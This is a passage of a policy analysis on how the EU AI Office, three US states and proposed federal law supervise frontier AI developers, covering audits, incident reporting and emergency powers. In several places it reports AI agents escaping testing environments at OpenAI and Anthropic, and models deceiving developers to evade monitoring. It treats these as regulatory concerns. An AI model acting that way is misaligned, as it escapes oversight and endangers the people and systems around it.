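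The Office asked a smaller group, including some developers of the most advanced models, about safety. Its questions covered how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. An auditor would ask similar questions about a company's controls. Virkkunen said that some providers had not received a request because the Office had been in close dialogue with them for months.

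The summer's testing incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic then became the priority. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office judged insufficient. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on loss of control. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

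Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Office needed to ask again because the companies' incident reports had not given the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If so, better reporting rules will not be enough, because a developer cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed.

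Both companies had replied to the Commission's requests by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both, that month or in January. The article's anonymous sources said the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would test the disputed question of whether the Act applies to models before release. The Commission officially confirmed only that it had sent requests and was studying the answers. It had announced no fine and no order to change or withdraw a model.

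The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself, according to the German trade site etailment, which cites the technology publisher Heise. It is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this but has not said which models it would test. These environments may matter more in the long run than another round of letters, because the right to demand a model's weights is of little use without a secure place to store them.

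### Staff and expertise

The Office is small for the job. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. When the Office's powers took effect, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described 38 more people joining it. But the official who spoke to Soares said those posts were a proposal that depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so the new staff may not be in place yet.

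Meanwhile, the omnibus law has given the Office more systems to supervise. Since 2 December, the Office has also shared responsibility with national authorities for enforcing a new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The legislators wrote that the Commission should give the Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but only in a recital and subject to the normal budget process.

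Pour Demain, a think tank, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, suggests the cheaper remedy of having the Office concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models. This is good advice for safety work, and the Office seems to agree, since it sent its August safety questions to a smaller group of recipients. Even so, 38 people would struggle to evaluate several new models a month while conducting two contested investigations.

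The Office can draw on outside expertise through the scientific panel and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist it has appointed as lead scientific adviser for work that includes testing models. Christoph doubts that this will help much, because few independent evaluators anywhere are qualified to assess a frontier model.

A group of civil society organisations, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, has made a more basic criticism in an open letter to EU leaders. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations. The record since August supports them. So far as is publicly known, the Office has asked questions and read the answers but has not used its power to compel access to a model, and an audit based only on written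 answers would not provide much assurance.

The Office's defenders can reply that it has had these powers for only four months. Christoph notes that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the DSA's rules taking effect, and that none of its early DSA cases produced a fine in the first year. He thinks the cases still changed how platforms behaved, because companies saw that the Commission would use its powers. Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter would follow a similar timetable. However, the team that enforced the DSA was larger and could draw on years of experience in competition law.

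### Independence from the Commission's politics

The AI Office is part of the European Commission rather than an independent agency. Its staff are Commission officials, and the Commission decides on fines. The Commission also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates with Washington. Virkkunen, who oversees the Office, is also seeking a global agreement on AI, which would need American support, through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

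A critic can reasonably worry that the Commission will soften a case to protect a trade deal, or pursue one to gain leverage. The timetable for AI rules can also change. The omnibus law postponed the main duties on high-risk systems by more than a year, officially because standards and national authorities were not ready.

On the other hand, the legislators did not change the August date for general-purpose models. The Commission also went ahead with its fine for Google in July, despite the likely reaction from President Trump. A small independent agency would face the same American pressure with less leverage, because only the Commission can weigh a threat against one company alongside the rest of the EU's trade with the United States. A developer that thinks a fine is political can also challenge it in the EU's courts.

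Those courts are less help when the Commission does too little. Once the Commission opens proceedings, it must issue a decision to close them, and a downstream provider whose complaint started the case has a right to comment first. The July regulation requires no decision if the Commission never opens a case. If January passes without proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the companies gave good answers or the Commission wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington.

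## US states as supervisors: California, New York and Illinois

American states have much less power over frontier developers than the European Commission does. California, New York and Illinois require every large developer to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue a company that doesn't. These laws do not let officials demand a model's weights or order a company to withdraw a model. Only Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor, which they must do every year from 2028.

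California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and is the only one of the three states' laws in force so far. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later.

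The three laws share most of their wording and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), use one core template. All three address "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

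| Task | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Statute lists topics; developer writes its own framework | As in California, but the framework must describe them "in detail" | As in California, from 2028 |
| Writing guidance and rules | Department of Technology recommends updates to definitions | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, on filings and federal equivalence |
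| Receiving reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Seeing unredacted material | No outside body | No outside body | Private auditor |
| Testing models | Developer, with any outside testers it chooses | As in California | As in California |
| Judging compliance | Attorney General, then a court | Attorney General, then a court | Private auditor every year; Attorney General and a court if there is a lawsuit |
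| Ordering changes | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, though the auditor may recommend some |
| Penalising | Attorney General: up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General: up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

The developer writes most of the standard it must meet. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer's framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from internal use. The statute doesn't set a minimum for any of them. A developer can also change or drop its commitments at any time without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

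Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the redacted information for five years. The California and New York laws give nobody outside the company a right to read it. It would mainly serve as evidence in a lawsuit, but an attorney general would first need some other reason to sue. An employee's report could provide one, and California and Illinois both protect safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) lists whistleblower protection among the features of all three laws, but New York's RAISE Act has no section on it.

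The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a first violation, a small fraction of the EU's maximum. The laws' main penalty provisions also cover only large developers, although smaller companies that train frontier models must still publish transparency reports and report serious incidents.

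### Emergency managers, lawyers and a financial regulator

None of the three states created a new AI agency. California and Illinois gave the work to the offices that coordinate disaster response. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) tells developers on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page how to submit incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use.

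An emergency agency is a sensible place to send urgent warnings because it is used to acting quickly on incomplete information and can bring in police and other services. It has less experience judging whether a company's risk assessment is sound. The incident reports may not help much, since the law requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident and whether it involved internal use. The agency therefore needs staff who know which follow-up questions to ask.

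California has started to recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies it oversees. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, notes that one of its 13 writers has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services. Another has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has gone to OpenAI.

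New York chose its Department of Financial Services, which licenses and examines banks and insurers. This looks like the best fit of the three, because the department already knows how to question a large company about its internal controls year after year. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* doesn't give the department's new office a bank examiner's powers. The Act lets the office receive reports, register developers and pass information on, but not send examiners into a developer's offices or read its internal files. It also includes rule-making authority, which may let the office fill in some detail without new legislation.

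The attorneys general have trial lawyers and experience of suing large companies, but they depend on others for technical judgement and sometimes for the facts. In Illinois, developers send incident reports directly to the Attorney General as well as to the agency. In New York, developers send the reports to the financial regulator's office, which is only required to "consider" passing them on to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue over them.

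The states also differ in which authorities they can share reports with. California and Illinois may forward incident reports to their own governor, legislature and agencies and to the federal government, but their sharing clauses list no other state or foreign regulator. New York may, at its discretion, send incident reports and the summaries of risks from internal use to "other governmental entities". On a plain reading, New York could therefore warn California or even the European AI Office about a dangerous model.

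Funding is less of a problem than expertise, because New York and Illinois will each charge large developers a proportionate share of the cost of administering its law. Both states also require these developers to file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and contacts, and to renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. An unregistered developer in Illinois faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which the agency can impose itself after a hearing.

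### The Illinois audit

Advocates also sought a mandatory audit in California and New York, but the provision was dropped from both laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois's annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The final text from the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditing firm to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that hires AI specialists as subcontractors could therefore qualify. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants developed the standards usually known by that name for auditing financial statements, and no equally settled set exists for AI safety.

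Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. These rules would stop an auditor from owning shares in the company it audits, but they might not stop it from selling that company consulting services, because the Act doesn't define "financial interest". The developer also chooses its auditor and can hire a different one the next year, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to have a licence or state approval.

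The auditor is entitled to all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for documents that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal, but they could slow an audit considerably. The Act does not mention staff interviews or model tests. An auditor could hardly assess a company's controls without interviewing staff, but would have to negotiate for those interviews.

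The auditor then writes a signed report, which must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real responsibility for them;
- the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

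Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Act doesn't entitle either office to the unredacted report. Even if they ask the developer for the report, they get it "with redactions". A later section exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the two offices from freedom of information requests, but this only covers the possibility that they obtain one another way, perhaps through a lawsuit or from a company that volunteers it.

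If an auditor finds that a developer skipped a promised security check, and the developer redacts the details because they would help a hacker, the Attorney General would learn that the check was skipped but perhaps not how serious the lapse was. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as security allows, and must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

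The auditor checks whether a company does what the section requires, which includes following its own framework, but not whether the framework is any good. Suppose one developer promises a month of biological weapons tests before each release and runs only three weeks, while another promises a single afternoon of tests and completes them. The auditor would have to report the first developer's deviation if it was material, but could find nothing wrong at the second, even though the first had tested its model far more thoroughly. The auditor's recommendations also cover only how the company could comply better, not how it could be safer.

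A cautious company might respond by promising less in its framework. The audit could still help, because the public can read and compare the frameworks, and a company that weakens its commitments has to explain why. An audit also makes it harder for a company to publish an impressive framework and then ignore it. Legislators who wanted auditors to judge a framework's quality would first have had to agree on what a good one contains.

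The audit covers only the section on frameworks and transparency, which does not include the duty to report critical safety incidents or the protections for whistleblowers. An auditor will check how the company's framework deals with incidents, but the Act does not require a finding on whether the company reported every incident to the state.

A bad audit has no automatic consequence. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer fails to have an audit done or breaks its own framework, but would have to prove the case in court. The list of violations doesn't mention obstructing the auditor, so to penalize obstruction the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without proper access is not the audit the Act requires.

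### Deferring to federal rules

Each of the three laws has an equivalence clause, which lets a developer meet a federal standard instead of some or all of the state's own. The clauses in California and New York cover only incident reports. The New York office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own, and a developer that opts in is then "deemed in compliance" with the state's reporting duty. The developer must still send New York a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal government.

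The Illinois clause covers the whole law, including the audit. A developer that opts in is "deemed in compliance with this Act to the extent that" it meets the designated federal standard. The conditions are correspondingly tougher, because the federal standard must itself require independent third-party audits. The federal government's current arrangements for testing models are voluntary, so Illinois has no federal standard to defer to yet.

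Read literally, the Illinois clause might exclude a federal law that copied the state's own audit exactly. A federal standard qualifies only if it requires audits of the developer's risk assessments and its "critical safety incident reporting", but the Illinois audit doesn't cover the section on incident reporting.

In New York and Illinois, a developer that opts to follow the federal standard and then fails to meet it has violated state law. A state attorney general could therefore enforce federal guidance that federal officials cannot. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the option to defer to a federal standard would protect these laws from the Trump administration's efforts to displace them.

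None of the clauses recognises another state's rules, or the EU's. A developer must therefore file separately in each state, although it can write one framework for all three. Mondaq reports that OpenAI published such a framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. Local governments in California and Illinois cannot add their own rules, because the legislatures reserved the regulation of catastrophic AI risk management, or of frontier models altogether, for the state.

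### California's first year

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said after the law's first month in force that it was too soon to judge it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The law has now been in force for eleven months, and the public still knows little about how it has worked. Incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised account of incidents is not due until 2027.

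Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to avoid both regulating too early, which may lock in bad rules, and acting too late. The law trusts companies to design their own safety practices, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a role in checking it. In the American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey also supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

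So far, California has trusted developers more than it has checked their claims. Singer and colleagues want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The testing incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026 suggest they are right about reporting, because SB 53 might not have required either company to tell California about the incidents.

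California's law defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A model that breaks out of a cybersecurity test and into another company's servers, without hurting anyone, could fall outside all four. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their laws could miss the same incident despite having shorter reporting deadlines.

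California has begun to change its approach to audits. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, included them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In February, Wiener predicted that audits might return under the next governor, but Newsom himself signed two laws on AI assessment and auditing in September. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports.

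On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that would go much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would have to pass these proposals into law. Their call for compulsory independent testing suggests that SB 813 alone does not require it.

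If California adopted them, it would take on most of the tasks that SB 53 leaves to developers or to nobody, and it would need far more technical staff. Bailey's point about the pace of change applies here, because a baseline that officials write in 2027 could be out of date by the time a court enforces it. But a developer's own framework can also go out of date, and the developer has less reason to replace it with a stricter one.

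### Whether states should do this work

The most common argument for state action is that Congress has not acted. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to leave AI unregulated while telling the states to do the same. In the Daily Herald, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. Newsom has also called for national regulation. All three defend state supervision largely as a substitute for a federal law they would welcome.

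Trooper Sanders (2026), in *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI*, makes a more positive case for the states, arguing that they already regulate health care, insurance, education and professional licensing, and that people turn to state and local officials first when something goes wrong. This is persuasive for AI in hospitals and schools, where the state knows the setting and licenses the staff. It is weaker for frontier models themselves, because no state has long experience judging whether a developer can contain a model that finds security flaws better than people do.

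Opponents of state laws worry that developers will have to satisfy many different regulators. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues for a single federal statute that overrides state law, because a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". So far, however, the three frontier laws are similar, with the same compute threshold, the same revenue threshold and nearly the same list of topics. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and has described the three laws as the beginnings of a de facto national framework. That endorsement counts against the claim that the laws are unworkable, although it may also mean that they require little that OpenAI wasn't already doing.

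The objection will become stronger if the states' requirements diverge. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes a narrower law in Connecticut that concentrates on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If California writes its own safety standards and Illinois keeps its audit of companies' frameworks, a developer could need two sets of auditors assessing the same model against different criteria, because neither state's law currently lets it accept the other's audit results.

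California has the better claim to lead because most of the leading American developers are based there. So far, however, only Illinois, a host authority for these companies, has made audits compulsory. If a developer refused to hire an auditor in 2028, the Illinois Attorney General could ask a court to impose a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation.

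## The US federal government: voluntary testing and proposals for a national regulator

No federal law requires frontier developers to be audited or to let officials test their models. Federal agencies test models only when the developer agrees, and President Trump's executive order of June 2026 kept this testing voluntary. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create a national regulator in the Commerce Department. The table compares present practice with the bill as introduced in July 2026.

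| Task | Federal government now | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Nobody | Under Secretary of Commerce sets minimum requirements; developer writes its own framework |
| Receiving reports | Nobody, unless a developer volunteers them | Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Gaining access | Agencies, if the developer agrees | Private auditors and, at the largest companies, licensed assessors |
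| Testing | Agencies, if the developer agrees | Developer and private assessors |
| Judging compliance | Nobody | Private auditor every year; a court if there is a lawsuit |
| Ordering changes | Nobody under an AI safety law | Secretary of Commerce in an emergency; otherwise a court |
| Penalising | Nobody under an AI safety law | A court, if the Attorney General or an opted-in state attorney general sues |

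### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the main civilian testing body, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the safety institute access to major new models before and after release.

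These agreements let CAISI find a flaw while the developer still has time to fix it, but CAISI can't order the fix or delay the release. A developer can also decline to sign, though if a model's weights are public, CAISI can download and test it without an agreement, as it did with DeepSeek's models in 2025.

CAISI also has no statute of its own, so a Commerce Secretary could shrink it or give its work to someone else. A discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026 would have written CAISI into law, authorised $100 million a year for three years, and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The bill that followed in July doesn't mention CAISI. Two prominent CAISI figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, left at around the same time.

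### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the leading role to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models exceed this threshold, after consulting other officials.

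The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A participating developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom it can choose together with officials. The partners' early access is meant to help secure critical infrastructure, presumably by letting defenders find their own weaknesses before attackers have a similar tool.

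The signed order gives the agencies less time than a May draft, which allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, to the list of people the agencies must consult, but it does not name CAISI.

Section 3 of the order says that it does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, still think the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. They also point out that a company that does not take part may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or in becoming a trusted partner itself. Companies that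 sell to the Pentagon may therefore have little choice but to take part.

The 60 days ended on 1 August. A Treasury-led clearinghouse was due a month earlier. Agencies and companies would use it to coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches. The order doesn't require the agencies to publish the framework, the threshold or the names of participating companies, so outsiders have little way to judge how well any of this is working.

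Even if it works as planned, the arrangement falls well short of an audit. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous mainly for its capabilities in biology might never qualify. Nobody checks the developer's security or its internal decisions. A classified result is of little use to a state attorney general or a European regulator, who may not be allowed to read it. The NSA's work includes breaking into foreign computer systems, which gives it unusual expertise but also an interest in these models that an auditor shouldn't have.

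The government does have less targeted powers, such as the export controls that contributed to the withdrawal of an Anthropic model. LawAI, a legal research group, argues in a commentary on the June draft that using powers Congress never designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company, is a serious problem that needs legislation.

### Who would do what under the FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft. According to LawAI, Trahan said the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the draft. The two then divided it among the House committees responsible for its subjects (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the part on frontier safety as H.R. 9925 on 23 July.

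The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, places some duties on every frontier developer and adds more for companies in two size tiers. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Affiliates' revenue and spending count toward these thresholds.

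A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a tier. A laboratory with no revenue could therefore spend $20 billion and remain outside both tiers. The regulator could raise these thresholds and the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but not lower them. This restriction is strange because small models such as o1-mini have already outperformed much larger ones on some tasks.

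A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would do most of the work. Within 180 days, this official would have to write minimum requirements for developers' frontier AI frameworks. The state laws set no such minimum, so a developer can satisfy an Illinois auditor by promising very little in its framework. A federal minimum could make such a weak framework unlawful.

The July text may not quite achieve this. Section 4 lists what a framework must contain without mentioning the Under Secretary's regulations, and its penalties apply only to violations of that section. A developer could argue that it owes no penalty for a framework that covers the listed topics but does not meet the regulations. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, so the omission is probably a drafting error.

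Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year. The provision closely follows the Illinois audit but gives the auditor more access, covering "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents. Very large developers would also retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which would judge whether their safety measures are good enough, not only whether the developers keep their promises.

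The Under Secretary would see material that no state official has a right to see. When a developer redacts something it publishes under Section 4, it must send the Under Secretary the full version. The bill is less clear about the yearly audit report. One clause entitles the Under Secretary only to a redacted copy, while the general rule on redactions seems to require the full one. The bill does not expressly let the Under Secretary's staff search a developer's offices or test a model themselves, so they would depend on developers' reports and the findings of private auditors and assessors.

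The bill would more clearly improve incident reporting. Every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including "loss of control" of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. This definition would probably have covered the summer's escapes from testing environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, although the bill leaves "loss of control" undefined. The definition in the three state laws might have missed those escapes.

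The Under Secretary could not impose fines, so the US Attorney General would have to sue and ask a court for an injunction and up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a separate violation, so a year-long breach could cost up to $365 million. That would matter even to a large company, unlike the single $1 million penalty for a first violation under state law.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and risk reports and to bring the same lawsuits. They would normally have to notify the federal government before suing, and the US Attorney General could intervene. If the US Attorney General had already sued a developer over a violation, states could not sue over it too. If a state had sued first, its case would pause, and could resume if the federal case ended without a ruling on the merits. This arrangement protects against federal inaction, but less well against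 a weak federal case that ends in a settlement, because a binding settlement could prevent the state from resuming its own case.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 gives the bill's most forceful power to the Secretary of Commerce rather than the Under Secretary. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the states do. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

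An emergency would run roughly as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
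3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the appeals court there. The district court can set it aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover modified versions of the model, later models trained largely on its outputs, and anyone who knowingly helps the developer evade it, which could include a cloud company that hosts the model. It probably wouldn't cover a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was acting alone.

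The weak point is the first 45 days, because no court could review a provisional order before a final one existed, except on a claim that the power itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse and never issued a final one, the developer might lose six weeks of work without any judge considering whether the order was justified. The bill does bar a second provisional order on the same facts. One can defend the delay, since a judge who paused an order during a real emergency could not undo the consequences, but it makes the Secretary's judgement and independence very important.

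The Secretary also leads the department that promotes American exports and licenses sales of AI chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House Democrats have begun to investigate whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his handling of a company suspected of smuggling chips. Whatever its findings, the investigation illustrates why some people would want an officer with fewer competing duties to hold this power.

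Section 8 also addresses part of LawAI's complaint. It would become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still use export controls or procurement law if it gave a different reason, and companies would probably go to court over what the real reason was.

### An office without a budget

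Critics of the bill point out that little of it concerns the office that would carry out nearly all of its provisions. The bill defines the Under Secretary in a single line, as an official "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". No section establishes an office, authorises money for it or lets it pay enough to attract people who could work at a frontier lab. The Under Secretary could charge fees only to cover the cost of registering large developers. Unlike other under secretaries of commerce, this one would not need the Senate's approval.

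The 180-day deadlines make this worse. In that time the Secretary would have to find someone for the job, and that person would have to hire staff, consult the public and issue regulations on frameworks, IVOs and what counts as a substantial change to a model. CAISI already has staff and relationships with developers. The EU's AI Office had a year between the start of developers' duties and the start of its own enforcement powers, and it still has only a few dozen people working on safety.

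The sponsors do not seem to have answered this criticism directly. They could fairly reply that Congress normally funds agencies through separate appropriations laws, and that dividing the June draft among committees left some of the supporting provisions in other bills. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House also referred H.R. 9925 to its Science Committee, which oversees federal research and technology programmes and could add what is missing. Appointment by the Secretary would also avoid months of waiting for a Senate vote. If Congress passed the July text alone, however, the regulator would have very difficult work to do without assured means of doing it.

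The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which also works on auditing, is more positive, calling the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" in comments released by Trahan's office and carried by Capitol Releases. AVERI also asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, but Section 9 of the July text does not provide for this.

### A ceiling, a floor or neither

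The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, and Congress can choose how much state law a new statute displaces. It can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further than the federal rules, or a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules. If the statute does not expressly displace any state law, courts would block a state rule only where it conflicted with the federal one, for example because a company could not obey both.

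Section 9 of the July bill would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets.

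The June draft had a broader freeze that would also have applied to California's rules on disclosing training data, but it would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The July version covers fewer subjects and has no expiry date.

The wording has at least two problems. A state could argue that a duty it imposed before the federal law passed isn't "new", though the word "enforce" and the sponsors' stated aim count against that reading. The three areas are also oddly chosen if the purpose is to protect developers from burdensome state rules. Section 9 would displace California's existing duty to publish a framework. But Governor Newsom's advisers also want a power to order a company to shut down a model, and on a plain reading Section 9 might allow that, because such an order isn't a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A court might still block the power on the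 ground that it conflicts with the Secretary's emergency powers.

The bill would also leave a temporary gap, because its ceiling would apply as soon as it became law, while large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. During that year, neither state nor federal rules would require a framework from a company in California that has had to publish one since January 2026. AVERI's request would easily fix this.

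Technology companies make the main case for a federal ceiling on state AI regulation. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel in Washington on 1 December that what matters is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not". He warned that states may define AI products differently and that small companies would suffer most. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which rests on the association's own assumptions.

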